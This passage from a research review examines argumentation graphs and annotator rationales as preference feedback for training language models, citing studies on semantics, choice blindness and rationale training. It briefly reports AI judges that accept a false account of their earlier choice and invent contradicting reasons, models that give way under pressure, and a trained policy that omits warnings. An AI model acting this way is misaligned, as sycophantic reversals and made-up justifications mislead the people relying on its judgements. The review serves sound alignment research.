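The gap matters for training whatever its cause. Rahwan and colleagues advise designers of persuasive software to avoid bringing up an objection even when the software can answer it. A policy trained on human ratings could learn to do the same, leaving out warnings that a careful adviser would raise and then address. Dung's semantics removes this incentive because a fully refuted objection doesn't affect whether the answer is accepted. DF-QuAD keeps some of the incentive: with base scores of 0.5, an answer that includes an objection and its rebuttal ends at 0.375, compared with 0.5 if it omits both.

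### Which semantics fits best

The standard semantics all agree on simple reinstatement, so distinguishing them requires graphs with cycles. One such graph has an argument, an objection to it, and two replies to the objection that contradict each other. As in the dispute over the antibiotics warning, grounded semantics leaves the argument undecided, while preferred semantics with the sceptical rule accepts it. In a second study with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues found that confidence in the argument recovered as much with two contradictory replies as with a single reply. This result favours preferred semantics over grounded.

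It does so only if participants had the same graphs in mind as the researchers, and many probably didn't. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the Dubai arguments to 27 students and 14 experts in argumentation. The students judged the supposedly one-way attacks to be one-way only 17% of the time, and the experts 44% of the time. Participants usually judged them to be mutual, which is reasonable, since "the battery is new" and "the battery isn't working" count against each other. If the objection and the reply attack each other, Dung's semantics no longer clearly accepts the first argument, so the theory would predict a lower rating.

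Cramer and Guillaume then wrote arguments that people did read as intended and gave them to 130 students in Luxembourg. The students marked each argument as accept, reject or undecided, discussed their answers in small groups, and answered again alone. Where preferred and grounded semantics made different predictions on the pattern with two conflicting replies, preferred semantics correctly predicted 100% of the answers about scientific claims and 97.5% of those about calculations, while grounded semantics predicted 0% and 2.5%. For news reports, preferred semantics predicted 67.5% and grounded semantics 27.5%. One news item was about Donald Trump shooting a lion, and some students probably rejected it for reasons that weren't in the graph.

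A harder pattern replaced the two conflicting replies with three that attack each other in a circle. Preferred semantics accepts none of the arguments in this pattern. A newer rule called CF2 treats each loop of attacks separately and picks as many arguments from it as it can without a conflict, even if they don't defend themselves. Here it picks one of the three replies, and any of them defeats the objection, so the original argument is accepted. Of the answers that could distinguish between the semantics, CF2 predicted 56% and the other two predicted 12%. The remaining 32% fitted none of them.

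In the follow-up, *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) tried to exclude outside knowledge by inventing an island whose inhabitants say where treasure is and accuse each other of lying. Sixty-one students judged arguments from 12 graphs, with drawings of the attacks beside the text. CF2 semantics predicted 75.5% of their answers, grounded semantics 75.0% and preferred semantics 68.4%. Three other semantics did no better than preferred, and guessing would predict 33%.

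The good result for grounded semantics is less impressive than it looks because it left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so a student who always ticked "undecided" would have matched it on 80% of them. Of the 49 students who answered coherently, 22 departed from grounded semantics only in incoherent answers, if at all, which suggests that many chose "undecided" at the first sign of doubt. For the other 27, CF2 semantics predicted 79.8% of the answers, compared with 73.7% for preferred semantics and 73.1% for grounded semantics.

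CF2 is therefore the single rule that best describes how people who engage with a tangled dispute resolve it, although it did badly on a loop of six arguments. Comparing CF2 with the other rules matters only for graphs with cycles.

Whether a rule fits human judgement is a separate question from whether it is right. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities, and nobody rewrites probability theory to match. A misfit matters if the verdict is supposed to represent what the annotators think. If the verdict is supposed to be correct, a rule that departs from how people reason may even be an improvement, but someone has to show that it is more accurate, and none of these experiments measured accuracy.

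### Different people draw different arrows

Real annotators wouldn't receive a finished graph. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, presented two dialogues about flu vaccines to people recruited online and collected 40 usable responses to each dialogue. At five points in each dialogue, participants rated their agreement with every statement and said whether the statements were related as a reason for, a reason against, "somewhat related, but can't say how", or unrelated.

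The researchers intended each dialogue to contain a minimal set of attacks. In the first dialogue, no more than half of the 40 participants marked all of these attacks correctly at any step, 30% did so at the last step, and seven people did so at every step. Even when one speaker argued that the vaccine causes flu and the other directly denied it, only 52.5% of participants called the reply a reason against the claim. Another 22.5% called it a reason for the claim, 20% couldn't say how the two were related, and 5% saw no relation.

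These people had passed tests of language, attention and comprehension that about half of all entries failed. However, they were working out how other people's statements were related, with up to 28 pairs to consider in the longer dialogue. Someone who writes an objection knows what it is meant to attack, so annotators who draw arrows for their own arguments should do better. The study still suggests that a second annotator who checks the arrows will often disagree with the first.

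Participants also marked many supports that the researchers hadn't put in. Attacks can explain most of these, because an argument that defeats an objection to a claim helps that claim. But some supports don't depend on an opposing argument. For example, about three quarters of participants said that "the virus is only accompanied by stabilizers and possibly trace amounts of antibiotics" supports the claim that the children's vaccine contains no mercury. A graph for feedback therefore needs support edges as well as attacks, or it will lose part of what people mean.

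Participants used personal knowledge that they didn't always disclose, and new, correct information didn't always change their minds. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, also found that people's judgements matched the formal verdict in most cases, with some significant deviations. If the graph left out the dose, the doctor who rejects leftover antibiotics because the dose may be wrong would also appear to deviate from the formal verdict.

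### What seeing the graph changes

In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic (2022) tested whether seeing an argument graph helps people follow the formal rules. They gave 98 students in Belgrade 16 short sets of arguments to rate from very weak to very strong. All the students read the text, and 57 also saw the graph. The table shows how often each group's ratings followed five principles that theorists have proposed for gradual semantics.

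| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated additions don't change the ranking | 73% | 89% |
| Arguments in matching positions in one graph get equal ratings | 72% | 91% |
| Two graphs of the same shape get matching ratings | 25% | 64% |
| An argument nobody attacks beats any argument somebody attacks | 47% | 73% |
| An argument nobody attacks gets the top rating | 39% | 57% |

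The graph helped on every principle. But some of these principles require people to ignore what the arguments are about, and an annotator judging medical advice shouldn't do that. In the last row, for example, students who gave an unattacked argument less than full marks may just have found it doubtful, and a base score is meant to record that kind of judgement. So part of the improvement may come from people relying more on the arrows and less on what the arguments say.

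Dung's rules break the fourth principle because they accept a reinstated argument as fully as one that nobody attacked. DF-QuAD obeys it when every base score is 0.5 and there are no supports. Readers who saw only text followed the principle less than half the time, so it is hardly one that people already hold.

A later study, *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, only partly replicated these results. The benefit of seeing a graph did not extend to newly tested principles, including simple reinstatement, which determines the outcome of the antibiotics case. Among people who saw no graph, drawing one themselves improved compliance, and a short tutorial helped with several principles. These findings are encouraging for a feedback tool, because annotators would be drawing graphs anyway and a tutorial takes little time.

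### Defending a choice nobody made

The second problem is that the reasons in a graph may have had nothing to do with the choice. The classic evidence is a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they explained their choice by nonexistent differences between the stockings.

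In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. In the rest, many gave confident and detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect now known as choice blindness. Later experiments also found it for moral and political attitudes, though people noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

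Wu applied the method to the feedback used to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from an Anthropic preference dataset. After some comparisons, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only the answer they had chosen. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

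| What the explanation drew on | Share of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person noticed the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer originally picked | 34.5% | praise for details about Columbus missing from the answer shown |
| The substituted answer | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The finding that 91% of swaps went undetected makes people seem less aware of their own reasons than the table does. In over a third of cases, the explanation still fitted the original pick, so these people apparently remembered their reasons and didn't check the page. In about one swap in five, people clearly invented a reason. Language models sorted the explanations, with a manual check. People would probably have detected more swaps if the page had shown both answers. Some participants may also have noticed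 a swap without saying so, since nine described the swapping afterwards but had never objected to it.

The last row is at least as discouraging for argument graphs as the third. "Good response. I like it" contains no argument, and if a tool requires one, people may make one up.

Choice blindness is no argument for going back to bare picks, because an unstable preference gives an unstable label. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when coin-flipping would give 50%. Close calls do the most damage. In reward models that Wu trained, flipping 30% of the labels left the signal largely intact if the flips fell on the clearest pairs, and nearly destroyed it if they fell on the closest ones. (In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the answers, so the stored label at least matches the click.)

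AI judges have a related weakness. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, but the other six did in 4% to 33% of cases, and some wrote new reasons that contradicted their earlier ones. Removing the models' written reasoning from the conversation made four of them significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly and pressed the models to reconsider, 13 of them gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. Newer models may be more resistant, but a judge that can argue fluently for either answer can also produce an argument graph for either.

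### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking for reasons may also make the choice worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained experts had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. The ratings of students who only tasted and rated the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. The average was 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down whatever reasons are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to match.

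An annotation tool that asks for reasons after the choice may collect invented ones, as in the choice blindness experiments, while asking beforehand may distort the choice. Wu recommends asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose, which is close to what distorted the jam ratings.

Jam tasting is a poor model for some kinds of feedback, though. People can enjoy a jam without knowing why it tastes good, but the antibiotics answer is wrong because colds are viral. An annotator who stops to write that reason down may catch an error that a quick reader misses. Asking for reasons is riskier for tone, humour or style, where people can often tell which answer is better without being able to say why. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to pick only, pick then explain, or explain then pick, on questions with known answers.

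### What an invented reason is still good for

Suppose an annotator prefers rest and fluids to leftover antibiotics only because that answer was on the right, as people did with the stockings, and then explains the choice by writing that colds are viral. That isn't why the annotator chose the answer, but it is medically correct. Another person can check it, challenge it by suggesting that the infection is bacterial, or reuse it when another user has a cold. The choice alone allows none of this. For a developer who wants correct answers, where a reason came from matters much less than whether it holds up when checked.

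One of Wu's cases shows how such scrutiny could work. A participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate". A second annotator could defeat this invented reason by pointing out in one line that the answer never explains the name.

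But this defence works only for reasons that contain a checkable claim. It does nothing for "I like it" and little for "this one sounds warmer", yet developers now rely on preference data most where no program can check the answer. The defence also doesn't make the graph a record of what the annotator values. Mahesar and colleagues' method infers priorities from the arguments a person accepts, so if the stated reasons aren't the real ones, it would recover priorities the annotator doesn't hold.

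It also makes the graph one-sided. People who explain a choice defend the answer they are shown, and Wu's participants often did so even when it was the wrong one. Every point they make may be true, but the graph will contain supports for that answer and few attacks on it, and DF-QuAD counts unanswered supports at full strength. Checking each point can't reveal objections that nobody wrote down. Someone has to look for them, such as a second annotator who argues for the rejected answer, and that makes every graph more expensive.

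## Studies that collect reasons as well as choices

A reason that an annotator invented after choosing can still teach a model something if it is sound. But collecting reasons takes time that the annotator could spend labelling more examples. Researchers have measured parts of this trade-off since 2007, at first on tasks much simpler than judging chatbot answers. Most of their studies record reasons but not which reasons attack each other, so they test whether reasons improve training but not whether argument graphs do.

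### Highlights in film reviews

In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko trained a program to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. One of them went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that would persuade a reader to see or skip the film. They called these phrases rationales, and the average review had between eight and nine.

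The program gives every word a weight and adds up the weights to score a review. The researchers deleted a rationale from a copy of the review and required the program to classify the copy less confidently than the original, by at least a set margin. If deleting "a tedious experience" hardly changed the score, training would push the weights of those words towards "unfavourable".

With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. The researchers also timed four annotators on reviews with and without highlighting. Highlighting roughly doubled the time for three of them (by factors of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4) and multiplied it by 4.5 for the fourth.

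Zaidan and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of annotation at equal annotation time, but their figures allow a rough comparison. The table counts a plain label as one unit of time and a label with rationales as two.

| Reviews labelled | Of these, with rationales | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
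| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

With 1,600 units of annotation time, rationales give accuracy 0.8 percentage points higher than plain labels do. That is a difference of less than two reviews in a test set of 200, and it may well disappear for the annotator who took 4.5 times as long to highlight rationales. Highlighting only half the reviews is more efficient, since it gives higher accuracy than 1,600 plain labels in three quarters of the time. A developer might likewise get most of the benefit of argument graphs by collecting them for only a fraction of the dataset.

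The rationales helped only when added to the text. A program trained on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than one trained on everything except those phrases. So a developer should probably not discard the answers and keep only the reasons, even if the reasons are very good.

Highlights also don't record how reasons relate to each other, as the edges in an argument graph would. In some reviews, two annotators highlighted the same words as evidence for opposite verdicts. One such passage was "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". The sentence contains an objection and an answer to it, and a highlight doesn't record which part defeats the other.

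It is also unclear whether the human contribution mattered. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification*, a 2010 paper on the same kind of task, found that rationales produced by a program helped as much as human ones, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps the gain came mostly from directing the learner to the opinionated parts of a review, which a program can find without human help.

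### Experts who argue for single examples

Možina, Žabkar and Bratko (2007) developed a method closer in spirit to argumentation, called argument-based machine learning. An expert gives reasons for some of the training examples, and the learner must find rules that explain those examples using the reasons given. For example, if a doctor says that a patient has a bacterial infection because of a test result, the rule covering that patient has to mention the test. Without that reason, the learner could explain the case by the patient's age or postcode. Requiring the reason leaves fewer rules to search through, and the remaining rules should make more sense to another doctor.

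They built this into a rule-learning program called CN2. In a later dissertation, Možina reports that the version with arguments did better in every experiment. But each experiment needed an expert's time, so there were too few for a valid statistical test. Možina therefore also tried the method with false arguments, which didn't lower the quality of the learned rules. This tolerance makes sense for a program that still checks its rules against the data, but language models trained on rationales lack it.

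### Rationales for language models

The standard way to add reasons to preference training is to make the policy predict them. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, and added a second term:

loss = preference loss − γ × log P(rationale, given the prompt, both answers and which one won)

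The first term trains the policy to prefer the winning answer. The second, weighted by γ, rewards it for assigning high probability to the stated reason. For the antibiotics pair, the policy would learn to prefer the answer recommending rest and fluids, and to produce "because colds are viral" when asked why.

The researchers trained several open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, and used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers. In the main experiment, training without rationales levelled off at about 9,000 pairs, when the trained model beat the starting model around 60% of the time. Training with rationales reached the same win rate with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. On both datasets, the best models trained with rationales also won more than 60% of direct comparisons with models trained without them.

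The models trained with rationales wrote shorter answers, by a factor of more than five on one dataset, so a GPT-4o bias toward long answers can't explain their wins. They also did slightly better on trivia questions with known answers (35.7% against 34.9% on one dataset, 33.1% against 31.5% on the other). These gains are small, which suggests that most of the improvement was in style.

If one pair with a rationale is worth three without, an annotator could spend up to three times as long on it and still make the rationale worthwhile. But language models wrote the rationales in this experiment after seeing which answer had won, and usually the same model then trained on them. The experiment therefore shows that training on plausible explanations helps, but not whether real reasons from the people who chose would help more. Those reasons might even help less if they resembled "Good response.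 I like it", as many did in Wu's experiment on choice blindness.

The quality of the rationales strongly affected the results. Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales so that each one described a different pair, and the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. Možina's learner could tolerate a false argument, but a policy trained to reproduce explanations will reproduce bad ones too. An extraction program that mistakes attacks for supports would produce bad explanations of this kind.

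The model learned faster from general rationales ("clearer and more concise") than from detailed ones that cited specifics of the prompt and answers, though both kinds worked better than no rationales. Just and colleagues suggest that general reasons recur from pair to pair, so the model can reuse what it learns. This result is unfavorable to argument graphs, which consist mostly of specifics. The fact that colds are viral is the right reason to reject the antibiotics answer, but it applies to few other prompts, and a dataset would need many medical pairs before such reasons began to repeat.

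### What an annotator leaves unsaid

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use what a reason omits as well as what it states. In their main task, people choose between two mushrooms described by six features, such as colour, smell and weight. Someone who picks a mushroom and mentions only colour and smell implies that the other four features don't matter to the choice. The program can then swap any combination of those four between the two mushrooms and keep the same label. If the mushrooms differ in all four, there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 possible swaps, so one choice becomes 16 training pairs.

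The full method also asks which mushroom is better on each feature. In simulations, it needed fewer comparisons to learn the right reward than a method that used only choices, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 had to work out from people's own descriptions which features they cared about.

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online, 12 per question type, and had each answer 30 questions. The method kept its advantage with their answers. People who had to compare every feature took significantly longer than people who only chose. People who also described what mattered did not take significantly longer, but with 12 people per group, only a large difference would be likely to show up. The learning curves are plotted by number of comparisons rather than minutes, so this isn't an equal-time test either.

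In the antibiotics pair, the preference for rest and fluids is also consistent with the wrong lesson, that gentle answers are better than brisk ones. If the annotator's only stated reason is that colds are viral, the program could rule out that lesson by creating a new pair in which the brisk answer recommends rest and the gentle one recommends the pills, and keeping the preference for rest.

This is harder with text than with mushrooms. A program can't swap the tone of two answers without rewriting them, and Peng and colleagues give toxicity as an example of a feature that would be difficult to swap. It is also risky to assume that a feature doesn't matter because an annotator didn't mention it. The mushroom participants could list every reason because they had been told exactly what made a mushroom tasty. An annotator who writes about viruses may think it too obvious to mention that leftover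 pills could be the wrong dose, and the program would then treat the dose as irrelevant.

### Guessing the reasons from the choices

If reasons are expensive to collect, a language model might work them out from existing preference data. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the procedure of Constitutional AI backwards. Instead of starting with principles and producing preferences, they start with preferences and look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce them:

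1. A model sees a pair and the choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A model applies each surviving principle to the pairs and votes for one answer or the other, or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or that predict the choices badly, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

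Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human preferences to check that the method captures the preferences in the data rather than the model's own. Without inferred principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles inferred from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on pairs it hadn't seen. On a test five times larger, it agreed with 34% without principles and 61% with them.

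The method can recover a rule that fits the choices, but many rules may fit equally well. It can also produce rules based on incidental details in the examples. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found that the algorithm had proposed "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce), and that such weak principles could remain in the late steps and displace better ones.

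*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with an item from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explain their choices in writing. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the assistant apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it says that it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

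The annotator wrote that the first answer came across as "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive, while the second was open to a playful request. A model inferring the reason from the choice might instead attribute it to the longer answer being more complete. Both explanations fit the choice, but they lead to different principles, one about tone and one about detail.

### A constitution from written reasons

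Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses a language model to turn the annotators' written reasons into principles, then groups, summarises and tests them much as the inverse method does. Five of its principles come from these reasons, and another five come from PRISM, a survey in which people described the values they want AI to follow in general. The researchers compared these ten principles with ten that the inverse method had inferred from the HelpSteer2 choices alone.

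They recruited 101 people online. Fifty-one of them saw both constitutions and compared them.

| Question | Preferred grounded | Preferred inverse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

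The other 50 people rated single principles, three from each list, without seeing either list as a whole. The difference almost vanished, with both sets averaging above 4 out of 5 for personal agreement and no significant difference on most criteria. The clearest gap was in fairness, where the inverse principles scored higher (4.33 against 4.08). Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles, since people reacted to what each list covered and what it left out.

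This result does not show that written reasons produce better principles, because much of the preference for the grounded constitution probably comes from the general statements in PRISM, which do not explain a choice. All 70 free-text responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the grounded constitution. In the HelpSteer2 reasons, words related to fairness appear in 0.7% of records and words related to safety in 2.5%, compared with 11.5% and 10.7% of the PRISM statements. The grounded method also groups and summarises principles differently. Isolating the effect of the reasons would require building both constitutions from the same pairs by the same steps, one with the written reasons and one without, and leaving out PRISM.

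The researchers trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, one on each constitution. The copies scored nearly the same on a broad knowledge test (62.4% and 62.1%) and on a test of social bias (42.3% and 42.7%). On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers judged that 11% of the grounded model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% of the other model's. The safety principles from PRISM may again explain this large difference.

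Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, try to improve the guesses without asking people anything. They have a language model play several personas who debate why one answer beat another, then derive principles from the competing rationales. On two sets of preferences about creative writing and similar tasks, their method predicted choices better on average than the single-pass method, and language models preferred the resulting constitutions. A debate can bring up more possible reasons. For the flurk, it might have produced "dismissive" as well as "incomplete", but the choice alone would still not have shown which of them the annotator had in mind.

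Even a correct list of principles can lead to different judgments depending on how it is applied and which model applies it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* took constitutions that the inverse method had produced from three datasets with six different models, and applied each of them in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and judged. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The results matched on only 73% of pairs. The interpretation of a single principle also depended partly on the model reading it. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model judged twice.

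### Edges that mean "wiser"

Among studies that collect reasons from people, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) comes closest to building an argument graph, though its edges have a different meaning from attack and support. Its 500 participants, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, each picked one of three difficult messages and were asked how a chatbot should respond to it. The messages included one from a Christian girl considering an abortion and one from the parent of a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework.

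A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in that situation. If someone began with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves. 97% of participants finished with a "values card", a short list of concrete things to attend to. One item on a card for the abortion case might be that the chatbot should look for ways to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing another agenda.

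The second stage produced the edges. GPT-4 wrote stories about a person who moves from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the graph gained an edge from the first value to the second, labelled with the context where it holds. One edge records that helping users put their own understanding into words is wiser than giving them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

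The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 edges. It contained only one small cycle, which the researchers ignored when they ranked the values. They then showed participants their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought their value was fairly placed, a high share for a subject like abortion.

Some of the agreement may be due to GPT-4's stories, though. The researchers prompted it to write stories in which the change looks like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people in either direction. Showing some participants the same two values with the story reversed would show how much of the agreement is due to the values and how much to the storytelling.

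An edge in this graph also contains less information than an attack. It records that people consider one value wiser than another in a context, but it omits their reasoning, which remains in the story. In that respect it resembles a pairwise preference between values. Edges are useful mainly because they can be chained: if people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, D gets credit for both. Klingefjord and colleagues calculate this credit with PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages. As more edges were added, "informed autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion expressed most often, rose towards the top of this ranking, while its position by direct votes fell slightly.

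The median participant took 15 minutes, so the whole graph took roughly 125 hours of people's time. That is a lot for 100 edges, but little if they can guide a model across thousands of conversations. The researchers did not train a model, so the study doesn't show whether the edges can do this. They plan to train one by identifying the context of a message, looking up the highest-ranked value for that context, and having a person or a model rate answers by how well they follow that value. The edges would determine the criterion for rating answers, and the ratings would then be used like any other reward score.

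### Merging several people's graphs

The moral graph pools judgements by majority vote on each edge. The same procedure can give badly wrong results on a graph of attacks. Suppose three annotators consider the advice to take leftover antibiotics (a). All three agree that the point that colds are viral (b) defeats a, and that the possibility of a bacterial infection (c) would defeat b if nothing answered c. Each thinks that something does answer c, but they disagree about what.

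| Attack | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b attacks a | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| c attacks b | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "There is no fever" attacks c | yes | no | no | no |
| "It began only yesterday" attacks c | no | yes | no | no |
| "The whole family has the same cold" attacks c | no | no | yes | no |

In each annotator's graph, c is defeated, so b stands and the advice to take the pills loses. In the majority graph, nothing attacks c, so c defeats b and the advice wins, even though all three annotators reject the pills. A direct vote between the two answers would have been 3–0 for rest and fluids. Courts with several judges face a version of this problem, which legal scholars call the doctrinal paradox, when votes on the separate issues in a case imply a different outcome from votes on the outcome itself.

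An alternative is to keep every attack that any annotator drew, which fixes this example because all three replies to c survive, but fails on others. Suppose annotator 1 thinks that c attacks b and that the lack of symptoms (d) answers c. The other two don't think c attacks b, but they think d is wrong because the user hasn't described all the symptoms (e). All three still accept b, but the combined graph contains the chain e → d → c → b → a, in which b is rejected and the advice is accepted again.

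The next table shows which properties carry over to the merged graph when every annotator's graph has them.

| Property shared by all the annotators' graphs | Majority vote on attacks | Keep every attack |
|---|---|---|
| A particular set of arguments is conflict-free | survives | survives |
| A particular argument has no attackers | survives | survives |
| A particular set is admissible | can fail | survives |
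| A particular argument is in the grounded extension | can fail | can fail |
| The graph has no cycles | can fail | can fail |

The first two rows hold because neither rule adds an attack that nobody drew. Keeping every attack preserves admissible sets because anyone who drew an attack on the set also drew a counterattack from the set, and both remain. Under majority voting, the attack may get enough votes to be kept while the votes for counterattacks are divided among several, so that none is kept, as happened above. Merging can also create cycles, as majority voting over preferences can. If three annotators draw X → Y → Z, Y → Z → X and Z → X → Y, each attack gets two votes and the merged graph is a cycle.

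Majority voting also corrects careless annotation less than one might hope. In the student essays, a second annotator confirmed an attack 59% of the time. If three annotators each draw a genuine attack with that probability, independently of each other, at least two of them draw it 63% of the time. Keeping every attack that any annotator draws would retain it 93% of the time, but would also retain more errors. If each annotator has a 5% chance of drawing a particular false attack, the merged graph includes it 14% of the time under this rule, compared with 0.7% under majority voting.

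It is safer to compute a verdict from each annotator's graph and then vote on the verdicts, or average the final strengths if the graphs have weights. This gives the right answer in both antibiotics examples. However, an argument that only one annotator thought of affects only that annotator's verdict. Showing everyone the pooled arguments before they draw their final graphs would let the other annotators consider it, but would require a second round of work.

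### Rubrics, the rival without edges

A developer would want to know what attacks add to a list of criteria before paying for any of this. Rubrics already supply such lists for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues proposed using them to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. The reward can be the weighted total of the criteria that an answer meets.

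Some distinctions can't be captured by any list of this form. For example, two objections to the antibiotics advice are that the pills may be out of date and that the user may be allergic. The reply to the first is that the packet shows a valid date, and the reply to the second is that the user took the same drug last year without a reaction. Four discussions of the advice illustrate the problem.

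| Objection raised | Reply given | Does the advice survive? |
|---|---|---|
| out of date | valid date on the packet | yes |
| allergy | no reaction last year | yes |
| out of date | no reaction last year | no |
| allergy | valid date on the packet | no |

A flat list gives each objection and each reply a fixed number of points. The first two rows together contain the same four items as the last two, so their totals are equal whatever the points are. No cut-off can therefore have both of the first two rows above it and both of the last two below. An attack graph gets all four rows right because it attaches each reply to one objection.

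A rubric writer can add the criterion "answers every objection that it raises" instead of specifying which reply meets which objection. The judge model then has to match replies to objections, and nobody sees how it does so. AI judges may therefore already use much of the structure that a graph would make explicit. A rubric for a single prompt can also do without many edges because its writer knows the facts. If the user has no symptoms of a bacterial infection, the writer can settle the dispute between c and d beforehand and write "advises against antibiotics". Edges should help more when the same reasons have to apply to many prompts with different facts.

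None of these studies compares a list of reasons with a graph of the same reasons. The nearest evidence comes from *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, which tested several ways of combining the same principles' votes. Under its priority rule, the most accurate principle that applies overrides the others. A decision tree can make one principle's effect depend on another's vote. The table shows how often each method reproduced people's choices on new pairs with an improved set of principles.

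| Method | Share of choices reproduced |
|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole list | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 64.6% |
| Many decision trees combined | 64.6% |
| Priority rule | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 62.3% |

Adding structure did not improve the results here, and the simplest rule did about as well as a language model. The paper gives a mathematical reason why the single tree did poorly. Small trees work well for rules in which one consideration overrides another, but poorly for rules that require counting. A tree would need at least 16,384 leaves to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles exactly. If people choose between answers by adding up many weak considerations, a method based on one consideration overriding another will miss most of those considerations.

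That is a limited warning for argument graphs. The program learned its priorities and trees from the votes, and no annotator had said which principle should defeat which. The principles were also broad, covering style and content, whereas an attack such as d on c concerns the facts of a single case. The scores measure agreement with people's choices, not how often a method found the better answer.

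## Experiments that train models with argumentation semantics

A few experiments run an argumentation semantics during training, which none of the studies that collect reasons do. These experiments come closest to the full proposal. In each, a formal rule computes something from a graph, and a reward model, a scorer or a policy learns from the result. They differ in where the arguments come from and in how much the rule contributes to the training signal.

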